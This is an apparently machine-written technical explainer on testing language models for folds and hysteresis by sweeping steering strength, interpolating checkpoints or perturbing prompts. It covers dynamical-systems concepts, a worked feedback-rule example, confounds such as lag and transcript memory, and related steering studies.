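# Testing language models for folds and hysteresis by sweeping steering, weights and prompts

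## Folds, hysteresis and other reasons behavior can jump

When researchers adjust a single setting of a language model in small steps, the model's behavior does not always change gradually. For example, a model that answers in English over most of the range may switch to French within one narrow interval. One possible cause is that a stable state of the system disappeared at that point, which mathematicians who study dynamical systems call a fold bifurcation. Researchers usually look for a fold by running the adjustment backwards. If the old behavior returns at a different setting from the one where it was lost, the system may have had two stable states between those settings.

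Three kinds of intervention suit this sort of experiment. Activation steering adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a coefficient called the steering strength, to a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Checkpoint interpolation blends the weights of two saved versions of a model. A mixing coefficient of 0 gives one version, 1 gives the other and 0.5 gives their average. Prompt perturbation changes the wording of the input gradually, for example by translating one more sentence of a long English prompt into French at each step. In each case, the quantity the experimenter varies is the control parameter, and the number recorded at each setting is the behavior score.

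A system shows hysteresis when its history makes it behave differently at the same setting on the upward and downward sweeps. Hysteresis does not prove that a fold occurred, and a fold can occur without it, which is much of why these experiments are difficult to design.

### States, basins and folds

The state of a system is whatever determines its next step once the control parameter is fixed. In a conversation with a language model, the state includes the transcript so far, and during training it includes the weights.

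An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which the system returns after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up there. A system with two attractors at the same setting of the control parameter is bistable, so its outcome also depends on its starting state. In the simplest cases, an unstable state lies on the border between the two basins. The system could in principle stay there forever, but the slightest push sends it toward one attractor or the other. At a fold, an attractor and an unstable state move toward each other as the control parameter changes, then meet and vanish. A system that was at the attractor must then move to a different state, possibly one far away.

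Many authors use "saddle-node bifurcation" as a synonym for a fold. *ND notes*, a course text on nonlinear dynamics, uses "saddle-node" for steady states in continuous time and "fold" for cycles and for systems that advance in discrete steps. It defines hysteresis as dependence of the steady state on the history of the parameters, not only their present value. An experiment testing for hysteresis must therefore give the system enough time to settle at each setting and carry something, such as generated text or trained weights, from one setting to the next. With fixed weights and an identical prompt, a model computes the same next-token probabilities (apart from rounding differences) whatever the experimenter ran earlier, so a sweep that resets everything at every setting cannot show hysteresis.

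The study of such jumps across many sciences draws heavily on catastrophe theory, which the French mathematician René Thom set out in a 1972 book. Zeeman, who popularized the theory, described its subject as smooth surfaces of equilibrium and the sudden changes that follow when the equilibrium breaks down. Later writers listed observable signs, or "catastrophe flags": scores that cluster around two values, a range between them where the system never settles, sudden jumps, hysteresis, and divergence (nearly identical starting conditions with very different endings). An experimenter can check for these without knowing the system's equations. Each flag also has other causes, so finding one is only a reason to investigate further.

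### A worked example

A one-line feedback rule shows both a fold and a convincing imitation of one. Let m be a number between −1 and +1, where −1 stands for text wholly in English and +1 for text wholly in French. At each step the next value is

m' = tanh(K m + h)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. K is the strength of the feedback, meaning how hard the present language of the text pulls on the next stretch of text. The control parameter h is an outside push toward French, such as a steering strength. This is a cartoon of a language model, though the choice of tanh is not arbitrary. When a softmax (the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities) has only two options, the difference between their probabilities is exactly the tanh of half the difference between their scores.

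A steady state satisfies m = tanh(K m + h), which rearranges to h = artanh(m) − K m. Each step multiplies a small deviation from the steady state by the slope of the rule, called the multiplier. Since the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², the multiplier is K(1 − m²). The steady state is stable when the multiplier is below 1, because deviations die out, and unstable when it is above 1, because they grow. The fold is where the multiplier equals 1.

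For K = 1.5, the condition K(1 − m²) = 1 gives m² = 1/3, so m = ±0.577. Substituting m = −0.577 into the formula for h gives −0.658 + 0.866 = +0.2075, and by symmetry m = +0.577 gives h = −0.2075. A fold also requires the rule's second derivative in m and its first derivative in h to be nonzero at that point. At m = −0.577, they are 1.73 and 0.67.

If h rises from −0.3 and m settles at each value, the text stays mostly English well after the push has turned toward French. At h = 0.2075 the English state, now at m = −0.58, disappears, and m climbs to about +0.92. As h falls again, the French state persists down to h = −0.2075, where m drops to −0.92, so the loop is 0.415 wide in h.

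| h | K = 1.5, upward | K = 1.5, downward | K = 0.8, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.69 |
| −0.1 | −0.89 | +0.80 | −0.39 |
| 0 | −0.86 | +0.86 | 0 |
| +0.1 | −0.80 | +0.89 | +0.39 |
| +0.3 | +0.94 | +0.94 | +0.69 |

With K = 0.8 the multiplier never exceeds 0.8, so there is no fold. The response is still steep, because the slope of m against h is (1 − m²)/(1 − K(1 − m²)), which equals 5 at the centre. As h moves from −0.2 to +0.2, m moves from −0.58 to +0.58, so an experimenter who tried only three or four settings would see what looks like a jump. If m has time to settle, the downward sweep retraces the same curve exactly.

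The border between these two regimes is at K = 1, where the two folds merge at h = 0 in a cusp. As K approaches 1 from below, the slope grows without limit. Just above K = 1, a very narrow loop opens. At K = 1.1 it is only 0.041 wide, so a sweep in steps of 0.05 could easily miss it. Not seeing a loop therefore limits how wide the loop can be but does not rule out a fold.

The same pattern appears in other fields because systems near a cusp are locally equivalent after a change of coordinates. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) uses this equivalence to study one standard equation instead of many specialised ones, and calls the equation's two folds the breaking and sustaining points. In *Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (2016), stress corresponds to h and the connectivity between symptoms to K. Strongly connected networks jump into depression as stress rises, and recover only after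 stress falls well below the level that triggered the episode. However, the equivalence holds only near a cusp, and it gives no reason to expect that a particular language model is near one.

One application comes closer to language models. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, studies a network design in which a small component, the router, sends each input to one of several subnetworks, or experts. In the model each selection raises the chosen expert's score slightly, while all scores decay. For two experts the score difference y follows

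dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

where a is the strength of reinforcement, T the softmax temperature, γ the rate of decay and h an outside bias toward one expert. Setting a = K, T = 1/2 and γ = 1 and writing m for tanh(y) gives the steady states of the worked example, with folds at the same values of h. In general two stable states require a > 2γT: reinforcement has to outrun decay. Kiselev suggests that common load-balancing methods work by moving the router out of this region, for instance by weakening the effective reinforcement. The derivation is exact for the reduced equation. The trained networks in the paper are very small, and Kiselev does not offer the version that sends each input to a single expert as a test of the fold formula.

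### Loops without folds, and folds without loops

*ND notes* gives other possible explanations of hysteresis besides a pair of folds, including the subcritical Hopf bifurcation. In this bifurcation, an unstable cycle surrounds a steady state and shrinks as the parameter changes, until it closes on the steady state and makes it unstable. The system then moves to another region, and restoring the parameter does not in general bring it back. An observer sees a sudden, irreversible jump even though the steady state still exists.

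Even a system with no attractor can trace a loop. One example is a running total that adds the current value of h at every step as h goes from −1 to +1 and back. The total is negative when h passes zero on the way up and positive when it passes zero on the way down, because the total includes all the earlier values of h. This matters for language models because a transcript also accumulates what came before.

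In the worked example with K = 1.5, a sweep can just as easily show no loop even though the system has folds. If the experimenter resets m to −0.9 at every setting, the outcome switches between English and French at h = 0.2075, where the English state vanishes, in both sweep directions, so there is no loop. If the sweep covers only h = −0.15 to +0.15, both states exist throughout, and a system that starts in the English state stays there in both directions.

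Randomness can also hide a fold. Language models usually sample tokens at random, and an unlikely run of tokens may carry the system across the basin boundary before the sweep reaches the fold. If such crossings happen often in both directions while the sweep is held at each setting, the two sweeps show the same mixture of states and the hysteresis loop disappears. Sweeping more slowly therefore weakens the hysteresis, even though the folds have not moved.

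Finally, a system may jump at a fold and never jump back, so the hysteresis loop never closes. Shocklab's course notes, *Imperfect Bifurcations and Catastrophes*, give an example in which one parameter of a standard equation is lowered until the lower of two stable branches ends and the state jumps to the upper one. When the parameter is raised again, the state stays on the upper branch for good. The feedback rule behaves the same way when K is varied. With h held at 0.1, lowering K from 1.5 destroys the English state at K ≈ 1.30, and raising K again recreates that state but doesn't return the system to it. An experimenter who required a second jump before accepting a fold would wrongly reject this one.

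### Five rival explanations

Apart from folds and other bifurcations, there are five ordinary explanations for an abrupt change: a steep reversible response, basin crossing, slow relaxation, memory in the text, and a measurement artifact. They predict different results when the experimenter reverses the sweep.

In a steep reversible response, as in the K = 0.8 case, the behavior changes fast but continuously, finer steps reveal the intermediate values, and the reversed sweep follows the same curve once the system has settled. The shape of the curve in one direction is weak evidence for telling this apart from a fold. *Realizing stock market crashes* (2013) illustrates the problem. It tests whether stock returns cluster around one value or more, then compares a cusp model of the returns with a smooth logistic one on half-year windows of data. The cusp model fits much better up to 2003, but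 for roughly 2003 to 2009 the two are indistinguishable or the logistic model is clearly better. The cusp model fits the 1987 crash but not the 2008 one. The main attraction of sweeping a language model is that an experimenter can reverse the sweep to settle the question, which economists cannot do with a market.

Basin crossing is a change of outcome while both attractors still exist. Suppose K = 1.5 and every run starts at m = −0.3. As h increases, the border between the basins passes −0.3 at h ≈ 0.14. Runs end in English (m ≈ −0.76) just below that value and in French (m ≈ +0.90) just above it. The jump is large and sharp, but the fold is at h ≈ 0.2075. Reversing the sweep leaves the jump at 0.14 if every run still starts at m = −0.3. A better check is to change the starting state. Starting at m = 0 moves the jump to h = 0, whereas a fold would stay where it is. If the state carries over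 between settings, a crossing needs a disturbance, such as an odd sampled reply. The reversed sweep may then show a loop, but its edges will tend to shift between repeats of the sweep.

Slow relaxation produces a loop when the sweep moves on before the system has settled. At K = 0.8, a small deviation near the centre shrinks by only a fifth per step, so it takes 21 steps to fall below 1 percent of its initial size. If a sweep changes h by 0.001 at a time and applies the rule once per setting, m near the centre lags its settled value by about 0.02, too low on the way up and too high on the way down. The two curves are then 0.04 apart, even though there is only one attractor. Applying the rule 20 times per setting nearly closes the gap. In a noise-free bistable system, the loop instead narrows toward a fixed width as the sweep slows, and for K = 1.5 that width is 0.415. Steep responses also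 tend to be slow, so a false loop is most likely where the response already looks like a jump. The slope at the centre is 1/(1 − K) and each step leaves a fraction K of a small deviation, so the response becomes both steeper and slower as K approaches 1.

Memory in the text is specific to systems that read what they have written. If an experimenter raises the steering strength and lowers it again within one conversation, the model processes each reply on the way down with a page of French above it, so the reversed sweep gives a loop. Waiting longer does not reliably remove the loop, since the earlier text remains in the input and newly written French may add to it. If the text carries the history, deleting the transcript or replacing it with an English one of the same length should remove or shift the loop. The old text may act as a passive record, like the running total above. It may also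 reinforce itself, with French producing more French as in the K = 1.5 case. The model and its transcript together could then be bistable even though the network alone has no second state. Finding the memory in the text therefore does not exclude a fold, but the fold would belong to the model and transcript together, not to the network alone.

Finally, the jump may come from the behavior score rather than the behavior. An experimenter who records only the sign of m in the K = 0.8 case sees a switch from −1 to +1 at h = 0, although m passes smoothly through zero. A score based on the most probable token jumps in the same way when one token's probability rises just past another's. When the sweep is reversed, the score switches back at the same setting. Using a continuous score, such as a difference of log-probabilities, removes the jump.

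Measurement can also produce apparent loops. With 20 sampled replies per setting and a true French share of one half, a difference of 0.3 between the two sweeps is within two standard errors, so it may well be chance. A judge, human or automated, who sees the earlier replies may rate the same text differently on the way back. The labels behind a score can also change meaning between sweeps. Kiselev trained a small two-expert model while moving the outside bias slowly up and then down, starting training at each value from the previous weights. The two directions gave different curves, which Kiselev attributes to the experts' labels, since the model is symmetric and either expert can take either role. History did affect the result, but a score tied to "expert 1" can differ greatly between two solutions that divide the work in equivalent ways.

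## Deciding what the model carries between settings and how long to wait

One forward pass (the computation that turns an input into next-token probabilities) depends only on the weights, the input and any steering, so hysteresis can appear only if the experimenter carries something from one setting to the next. The meaning of a hysteresis loop depends on what is carried. The waiting time at each setting also matters, because a loop can appear just because the wait was too short, and a genuine loop can disappear if the wait is too long.

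### Fresh-start and continued sweeps

A fresh-start sweep resets the system to the same starting state at every setting, while a continued sweep starts each setting from the final state of the previous one.

In a fresh-start sweep, the upward and downward curves should coincide apart from sampling and numerical noise. Numerical noise arises because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A server may change that order depending on which other requests it is processing. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token. Neither kind of noise depends on the direction of the sweep, so both should average out over enough repeats.

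If a clear gap remains, something has leaked between settings. A chat product may have kept a memory of earlier conversations, or the provider may have updated the model halfway through. Running the settings in random order helps to detect such leaks, because the direction of the sweep is then no longer tied to time. A fresh-start sweep is therefore a useful control even for an experimenter who cares only about hysteresis.

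Two fresh-start sweeps can also largely replace a continued one. In the feedback rule from the previous section, m' = tanh(K m + h) with K = 1.5, the jump occurs at h = 0.2075 when every run starts at m = −0.9, and at h = −0.2075 when every run starts at m = +0.9. Together, the two curves trace the same loop as a slow continued sweep. With a language model, the experimenter could start every run from a page of English, then repeat the sweep with a page of French.

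The runs in a pair of fresh-start sweeps are independent, so they can go in parallel, and one odd reply cannot affect the next setting. But the experimenter must already know roughly what both states look like and find starting texts in the right basins. A continued sweep can find the second state without this information. The pair strictly tests for bistability, not hysteresis. If a continued sweep shows a loop but a pair of long fresh-start sweeps does not, the most likely causes are lag and a transcript that accumulates history.

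### What can pass from one setting to the next

The most obvious thing to carry between settings is the full transcript. A loop then shows memory in the text. That memory may or may not reinforce itself, and waiting longer does not reliably remove it. The return half of the sweep also runs with a much longer input than the outward half, and length alone may change how a model behaves. A simple check is to hold the control parameter constant for as many replies as the whole sweep takes. If the behavior score still drifts, the parameter is not the cause.

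A truncated transcript keeps only the most recent text, so waiting time can be measured by how many times that text has been completely replaced. If the window holds 12,000 characters and each reply adds 600, 20 replies replace everything in it. After that, no text from the previous setting remains, and any remaining difference must have passed from old text into new text as the model continued it. A loop that persists through several complete replacements is good evidence of two self-sustaining states, although these are states of the model and window combined. A shorter window makes the test quicker but may leave too little text to sustain the second state.

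Cached keys and values are easier to overlook. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. Software usually stores these vectors to avoid recomputing the whole conversation for each new token. Suppose an experimenter adds a steering vector to the output of layer 15 while the model writes a reply. In every layer above 15, the keys and values for that reply are then computed from steered activations. Setting the strength back to zero stops the addition for new tokens but leaves the stored vectors unchanged, so the earlier steering continues to influence new text. Running the same text through the model again with steering off replaces the stored vectors with ones that depend only on the text.

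The experimenter can also recompute the cache at the new steering strength. Scripts that reprocess the whole conversation for every reply do this by default, so the earlier strengths affect later replies only through the wording of the earlier ones. Comparing a stored cache with a recomputed one on identical text separates memory in the activations from memory in the words. If the hysteresis loop narrows when the experimenter recomputes the cache with steering off, the activations held part of the memory. To check for rounding errors, the experimenter can recompute each token at its original strength, which should change almost nothing.

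Some systems feed a continuous vector back into the model in place of a written token. If that vector is the whole carried state, a hysteresis loop that stays open even when the sweep is slow suggests that the vector's update rule has two stable states. The experimenter can also disturb the vector slightly and measure the multiplier directly, which is much harder with text.

With continued training, the weights carry over from one setting to the next, as in Kiselev's router experiment. A loop then means training either reached different solutions at the same setting or had not finished. Many optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so the experimenter has to decide whether to reset them between settings.

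### Evidence from loops that feed text back

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) compared several rules for carrying text from one step to the next. Each main run had 30 steps. At each step, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote up to 120 tokens, and a fixed rule used them to build the next input. The append rule added the new text to the old, the replace rule kept only the new text, and the dialog rule added the new text as a labelled turn in a conversation between two roles. In the standard setup, all three kept only the last 12,000 characters.

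At step 15, Kaplanski injected a passage from the late output of a different run of the same kind, at doses of 20 to 400 tokens in the main experiment. This single injection tests whether a text loop has another state in which it will stay, but it is not a sweep. Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters at each step into a vector and sorted the vectors into 12 clusters. A run counted as persistently redirected if it changed cluster at the injection and was in the new cluster at the final step.

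In the study's append loop, two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 35 percent of the time because of random sampling alone. After a 400-token injection, 67 percent of runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed counterpart, so the injection accounts for about 32 percentage points. Anyone comparing an upward sweep with a downward one needs a similar baseline, the typical difference between two upward sweeps.

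Persistent redirection was much rarer. In the append loop with the 12,000-character limit, it rose from 3.5 percent of runs at 20 tokens to 16 percent at 400. Kaplanski then repeated the experiment with the full history and larger doses.

| Injected tokens | Last 12,000 characters | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16% | 29% |
| 1,500 | not tested | 51% |
| 2,000 | not tested | 32% |
| 3,000 | not tested | 41% |

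The 51 percent figure comes from 100 runs and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 41 to 61 percent, so the dose at which half the runs stay redirected is uncertain. Kaplanski estimates it at roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The dip at 2,000 tokens mostly disappeared when the runs continued to 80 steps. The headline comparison, 16 percent against about 50 percent, is between runs that differ in dose as well as memory. At the same dose of 400 tokens, the figures are 16 and 29 percent.

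Kaplanski says the loop drifts back because the limit deletes the injected passage. The reported lengths do not fit this explanation well. The 14 steps after the injection add about 8,400 characters, so a 400-token passage (about 1,600 characters) should still be inside the window when the run ends.

The two experiments also differed before the limit could have had much effect. At the moment of injection, when the text had only just approached 12,000 characters, 34.5 percent of runs changed cluster in the limited version and 68 percent in the full-history version. Of the runs that changed cluster, nearly the same share stayed in the new one (46 and 43 percent). The clustering may have drawn different boundaries in the two experiments, which could explain the gap at injection. It is still plausible that losing the old text weakens persistence, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

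In the replace loops, the intervention destroyed the carried state. An 80- or 200-token injection changed the final cluster in 90 to 98 percent of runs, but the injected passage had become the entire next input, so each run had started again from a new text. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the runs were fragile. When Kaplanski showed the model the passage for one step but kept the model's own output as the next input, the rate fell to between 12 and 32 percent, no higher than the 35 percent by which undisturbed append runs differ. An experimenter who replaces the whole state with a reworded prompt at each setting is also running a fresh-start sweep, even if they meant to carry the state over.

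Repeated paraphrasing gives clearer evidence of attractors. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model generated 10 candidates, and the most probable one became the input to the next round. The texts settled into two-step cycles, in which each paraphrase closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. They measured this resemblance as 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, so an exact repeat scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60.

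An attractor should also withstand small disturbances. When Wang and colleagues altered 5 percent of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycles also persisted through random changes of prompt and of model. Changing the carried state did alter the cycle, which lengthened to three steps when the model had to avoid its previous paraphrase as well as the current text.

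These experiments do not demonstrate bistability. They never show two different cycles for the same sentence under the same instructions, and the authors did not vary any setting smoothly and then reverse it. The results still matter for sweeps. If a loop alternates between two forms and the experimenter reads the behavior score after an odd number of steps at each setting, the readings will alternate between the two halves of the cycle, which could look like a difference between sweep directions. Averaging the score over a whole cycle avoids this.

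Text loops also do not always settle. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes loops that contract from loops that diverge. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase text or translate it into another language and back, passing only the latest output to the next step. Some chains converged to a small recurring set of sentences, while others were still producing new sentences when the experiment ended. A loop that keeps producing new sentences has no settled score to wait for.

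In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, seven language models debated 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation moved toward an end region that depended more on the model than on the topic. This looks like an attractor, but if different starting topics lead to the same region, the loop may have only one attractor.

### How long to wait at each setting

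The dwell time is the number of tokens, replies, iterations or training steps spent at each setting. If it is too short, slow relaxation produces a false hysteresis loop.

In the feedback rule, the size of that loop depends on the dwell time. With K = 0.8, each step near h = 0 leaves 80 percent of a small deviation, so 51 percent remains after 3 steps (0.8³). The table gives the gap at h = 0 between the upward and downward sweeps when h goes from −0.3 to +0.3 and back in increments of 0.02.

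| Steps at each setting | Deviation left, K = 0.8 | Gap at h = 0, K = 0.8 | Gap at h = 0, K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0.17 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.002 | 1.72 |

A gap of 0.17 on a scale from −1 to +1 is large enough to be mistaken for hysteresis, but unlike the gap for K = 1.5, it nearly disappears when the sweep slows down.

Lag also affects the bistable system, mainly at the edges of its loop. The English state vanishes at h = 0.2075, but with 3 steps per setting m does not rise above zero until h reaches 0.30, so the fast sweep makes the loop look much wider than it is. Relaxation slows near a fold because the multiplier approaches 1. For the English state, the multiplier is 0.39 at h = 0 and 0.87 at h = 0.20. Just past the fold, the system stays for a while near where the state used to be. At h = 0.21 it takes about 70 steps to reach m = 0, so a dwell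 time that is long enough elsewhere can still put the jump at the wrong h.

Very fast sweeps can hide lag completely. Bisquert (2026), in *How Memristors Work*, demonstrates this with a model of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past. Its internal state x follows

τ dx/dt = x_eq(u) − x

where u is the voltage, τ the relaxation time and x_eq(u) the single equilibrium at that voltage. At very slow sweeps x keeps up with its equilibrium, and at very fast sweeps it has no time to move, so the loop vanishes in both cases. The loop is largest when the voltage crosses the transition region in about one relaxation time. Finding no loop at one speed therefore says little, and finding a wider loop after slowing down does not by itself show that the loop is genuine. A lag loop can widen before it narrows, so the experimenter needs several speeds, including some well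 below the one that gives the widest loop.

Bisquert also warns about the first cycle, because in memristors that keep their state between cycles, the loop shifts from one cycle to the next until the changes on the way up balance those on the way down. The same precaution suits a continued sweep of a language model, which means repeating the full cycle, reporting which cycle each curve comes from, and not treating the first one as typical.

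An experimenter can estimate the relaxation time of a language model loop by holding the control parameter constant, starting from two clearly different texts and counting the replies until their scores agree to within sampling noise. This is best repeated close to the jump, where settling takes longest. The sweep can then use a dwell time several times as long as the longest estimate. If the scores never agree, the system may be bistable at that setting, or the transcript may still preserve the difference between the starting texts.

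### When waiting longer closes a real loop

The gap of 1.72 in the table assumes that the feedback rule has no noise. Suppose random sampling gives the K = 1.5 system a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of crossing to its other state, and the experimenter pauses both sweeps at h = 0. The upward sweep arrives at m = −0.86 and the downward sweep at m = +0.86. Crossings in both directions then mix the two groups of runs, so each further step multiplies the average gap between them by 0.998. The gap is 1.41 after 100 steps, 0.23 after 1,000 and less than 0.01 after 3,000. Crossings are more frequent near the folds, where one basin is small, so the loop closes from its ends inward.

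Yadav, Green and Das (2026), in *Dynamic hysteresis in an autocatalytic reaction network*, simulated a chemical system with two stable concentrations and a supply that rose and fell periodically. They averaged the concentration over about two million noisy runs. The hysteresis loop was largest when the period of the supply was close to the system's relaxation time. It narrowed when they varied the supply more quickly or more slowly, and tended to vanish in the limit of very slow variation.

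This agrees with the argument above, but the simulations do not show noise closing a loop between two folds. At the paper's standard settings, the variation has an amplitude of 0.08, but the paper's equations imply that it would need an amplitude of about 0.28 to remove either stable state. The loop came from the delayed response of a noisy average, and most runs stayed near the low concentration.

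A good dwell time is therefore much longer than the time needed to settle within a basin and much shorter than the typical time between random crossings. If a text loop takes 20 replies to settle and crosses to its other state about every 30 replies, no dwell time meets both conditions. Kaplanski's undisturbed runs suggest this could be a problem in practice, since over a third of identical pairs ended in different clusters within 30 steps. However, a cluster is only a group of similar texts, so two clusters may well lie in the same basin.

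Lowering the sampling temperature makes random crossings rarer, but it also changes the system being tested. Keeping the individual runs as well as the average is safer. When noise has closed the hysteresis loop of a bistable system, the scores at a single setting still form two groups and individual runs switch between them, whereas a system with one attractor gives a single group.

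## Sweeping steering strength to find where behavior changes

Before reversing a sweep of steering strength, the experimenter needs a forward sweep to find where behavior changes. This is normally a fresh-start sweep, in which the experimenter clears the stored keys and values at every setting and gives the model the same prompt. It also shows how steeply behavior changes and whether the text is still coherent at that point, but it cannot show hysteresis.

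### Setting up the sweep

Most experimenters build the steering vector as a difference of means. They run the model on text that shows the target behavior and on text that does not, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used five prompts that elicit a behavior and five that elicit its opposite or neutral text, each paired with 20 questions. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with its own direction.

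The raw coefficient means little by itself, because activations differ greatly in size between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average activation norms (vector lengths) of 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A clearer unit is

steering strength = c‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where c is the coefficient, v the steering vector and h a typical activation at the steered layer. With vectors of length 1, the largest coefficients in their main single-feature sweeps (1,000, 400 and 10) come to 63, 52 and 29 percent of the norm.

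Raw units can also make similar effects look very different. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in a tool-using agent. In Gemma-3-12B, the strength that produced half the full effect was 2,320 in chat and 1,434 in the agent. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent. The raw differences are 886 and 12, but in both models the agent needed about 62 percent of the strength that chat did.

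The experimenter should say which tokens the average norm covers. In the Qwen model, the average norm was 1,577 over prompt tokens and about 840 over generated tokens, so a coefficient of 1,000 is 63 percent of the first and 119 percent of the second. Two vectors of equal relative strength can also do very different amounts of damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three Gemma features together, 58 percent of replies to unrelated prompts broke down, compared with 2 percent for random vectors of the same total length.

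The layer and token positions should stay fixed throughout a sweep, since changing either can move the threshold. Experimenters usually steer middle layers. Some steer every token of the prompt, and others also steer every token the model writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules in which the coefficient stays constant for the first few positions and then drops to zero, or fades linearly or exponentially. A single number can't describe such a schedule, so the experimenter has to report all of it.

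A reasonable first grid is 0, ±5, ±10, ±20 and ±40 percent of the norm, run in random order. Both signs are necessary because it is hard to predict which one will be informative. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to predict from each model's unsteered behavior which sign would show the damage from combining features, and were right for one model in three.

The same grid should include several random vectors of equal length, since adding any large enough vector changes the output. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots its steering curves for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) against a band from ten random vectors, and excludes settings where the text has degraded. On Gemma, the curves for critical-role vectors were already outside the band at a coefficient of 1,000 and were furthest from it at 2,000. The experimenter can then test more closely spaced coefficients wherever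 the behavior score changes most.

### What the theory of steering strength predicts

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified language model that has learned the next-token probabilities of its training data exactly. For each token z they define a quantity M(z). It is the average log-probability of z after contexts that show the target concept, minus the average after the contrasting contexts. Under their assumptions, steering with coefficient α multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on M(z), and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1:

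p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p₀(z′) e^{αM(z′)}

The rate at which log p_α(z) changes with α is M(z) minus the current average of M over all tokens. Increasing α raises that average, so a typical token gains probability until the average exceeds its M, then loses it. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which gain probability throughout, and those with the lowest M, which lose it throughout.

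A made-up example with three tokens shows the effect. Tokens A (M = 2) and B (M = 1) belong to the target concept, and token C (M = −1) does not.

| α | A | B | C | Target concept (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 100% |

The concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, while token B rises and then falls. An experimenter who scored only B would conclude that strong steering reverses the behavior, although the curve for the whole concept is still rising.

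The paper also calculates how steering affects cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Near α = 0, the increase grows with α². It has no linear term because the unsteered model already fits its training data as well as possible, so small steering strengths barely raise cross-entropy. At very large strengths, a real transformer behaves differently from the simplified model because each layer normalizes its input. The steering vector then outweighs everything else in that input, and the output approaches a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt.

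Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models and 12 concepts. At each strength, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether each reply contained the concept. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, except where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at the extremes.

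One suggested way to choose a steering strength is to find the largest one before the model's output clearly degenerates, then search only below it. The same limit suits a sweep, because a jump above it is weak evidence about the behavior of interest.

In this theory, each strength gives exactly one distribution for a given input, and the distribution changes smoothly as strength varies. Almost any transformer with a fixed input changes smoothly because it is built from continuous operations. (Networks that send each token to only a few experts are an exception, since the choice of expert can switch.) A real jump in the results usually enters later, through a cutoff in the scoring, the selection of a single token during decoding, or the model continuing the pattern of its own earlier words. Scoring the first token separately from the whole reply helps to show which of these caused the jump.

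### Sharp changes that should reverse

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why a smooth effect can look sudden. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. Belief here is a probability p, and its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). Steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength, and examples in the prompt add to them separately:

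log-odds = b + a·s + g·N^(1−r)

where s is the steering strength, N the number of examples, and a, b, g and r are constants fitted to the data. The exponent makes each further example count for less.

Suppose the log-odds of a behavior start at −6 and each step in steering strength adds 3. The probability goes from 0.2 percent to 5, 50, 95 and 99.8 percent. Nearly all the change happens in the two middle steps, although every step has the same effect on the log-odds. Adding examples to the prompt lowers the strength at which this change happens, so if steering has already brought the model close to that point, a few more examples can be enough to change its behavior.

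The evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about five personas, three of them harmful, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The experimenters read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This strongly supports the formula over the tested range, but only for one-word answers. The linear term also cannot hold at very large strengths, because normalization makes the output stop changing there.

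The formula doesn't depend on earlier settings, so if the prompt stays fixed, a downward sweep must retrace the upward one, however steep the curve. This corresponds to K = 0 in the feedback rule from the first section. But if the model's replies stay in the transcript, they act as further examples, and the number of examples depends on the history of the sweep. A continued sweep could therefore show a loop even if the formula were exactly right at every step.

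In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took an activation from Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it gradually toward another direction while keeping its length constant, and passed each version through layers 16 to 19. They then measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. In some regions, which they call basins, the output barely moved, so the layers were pulling nearby activations closer together. Between the basins were narrow bands where the output moved quickly.

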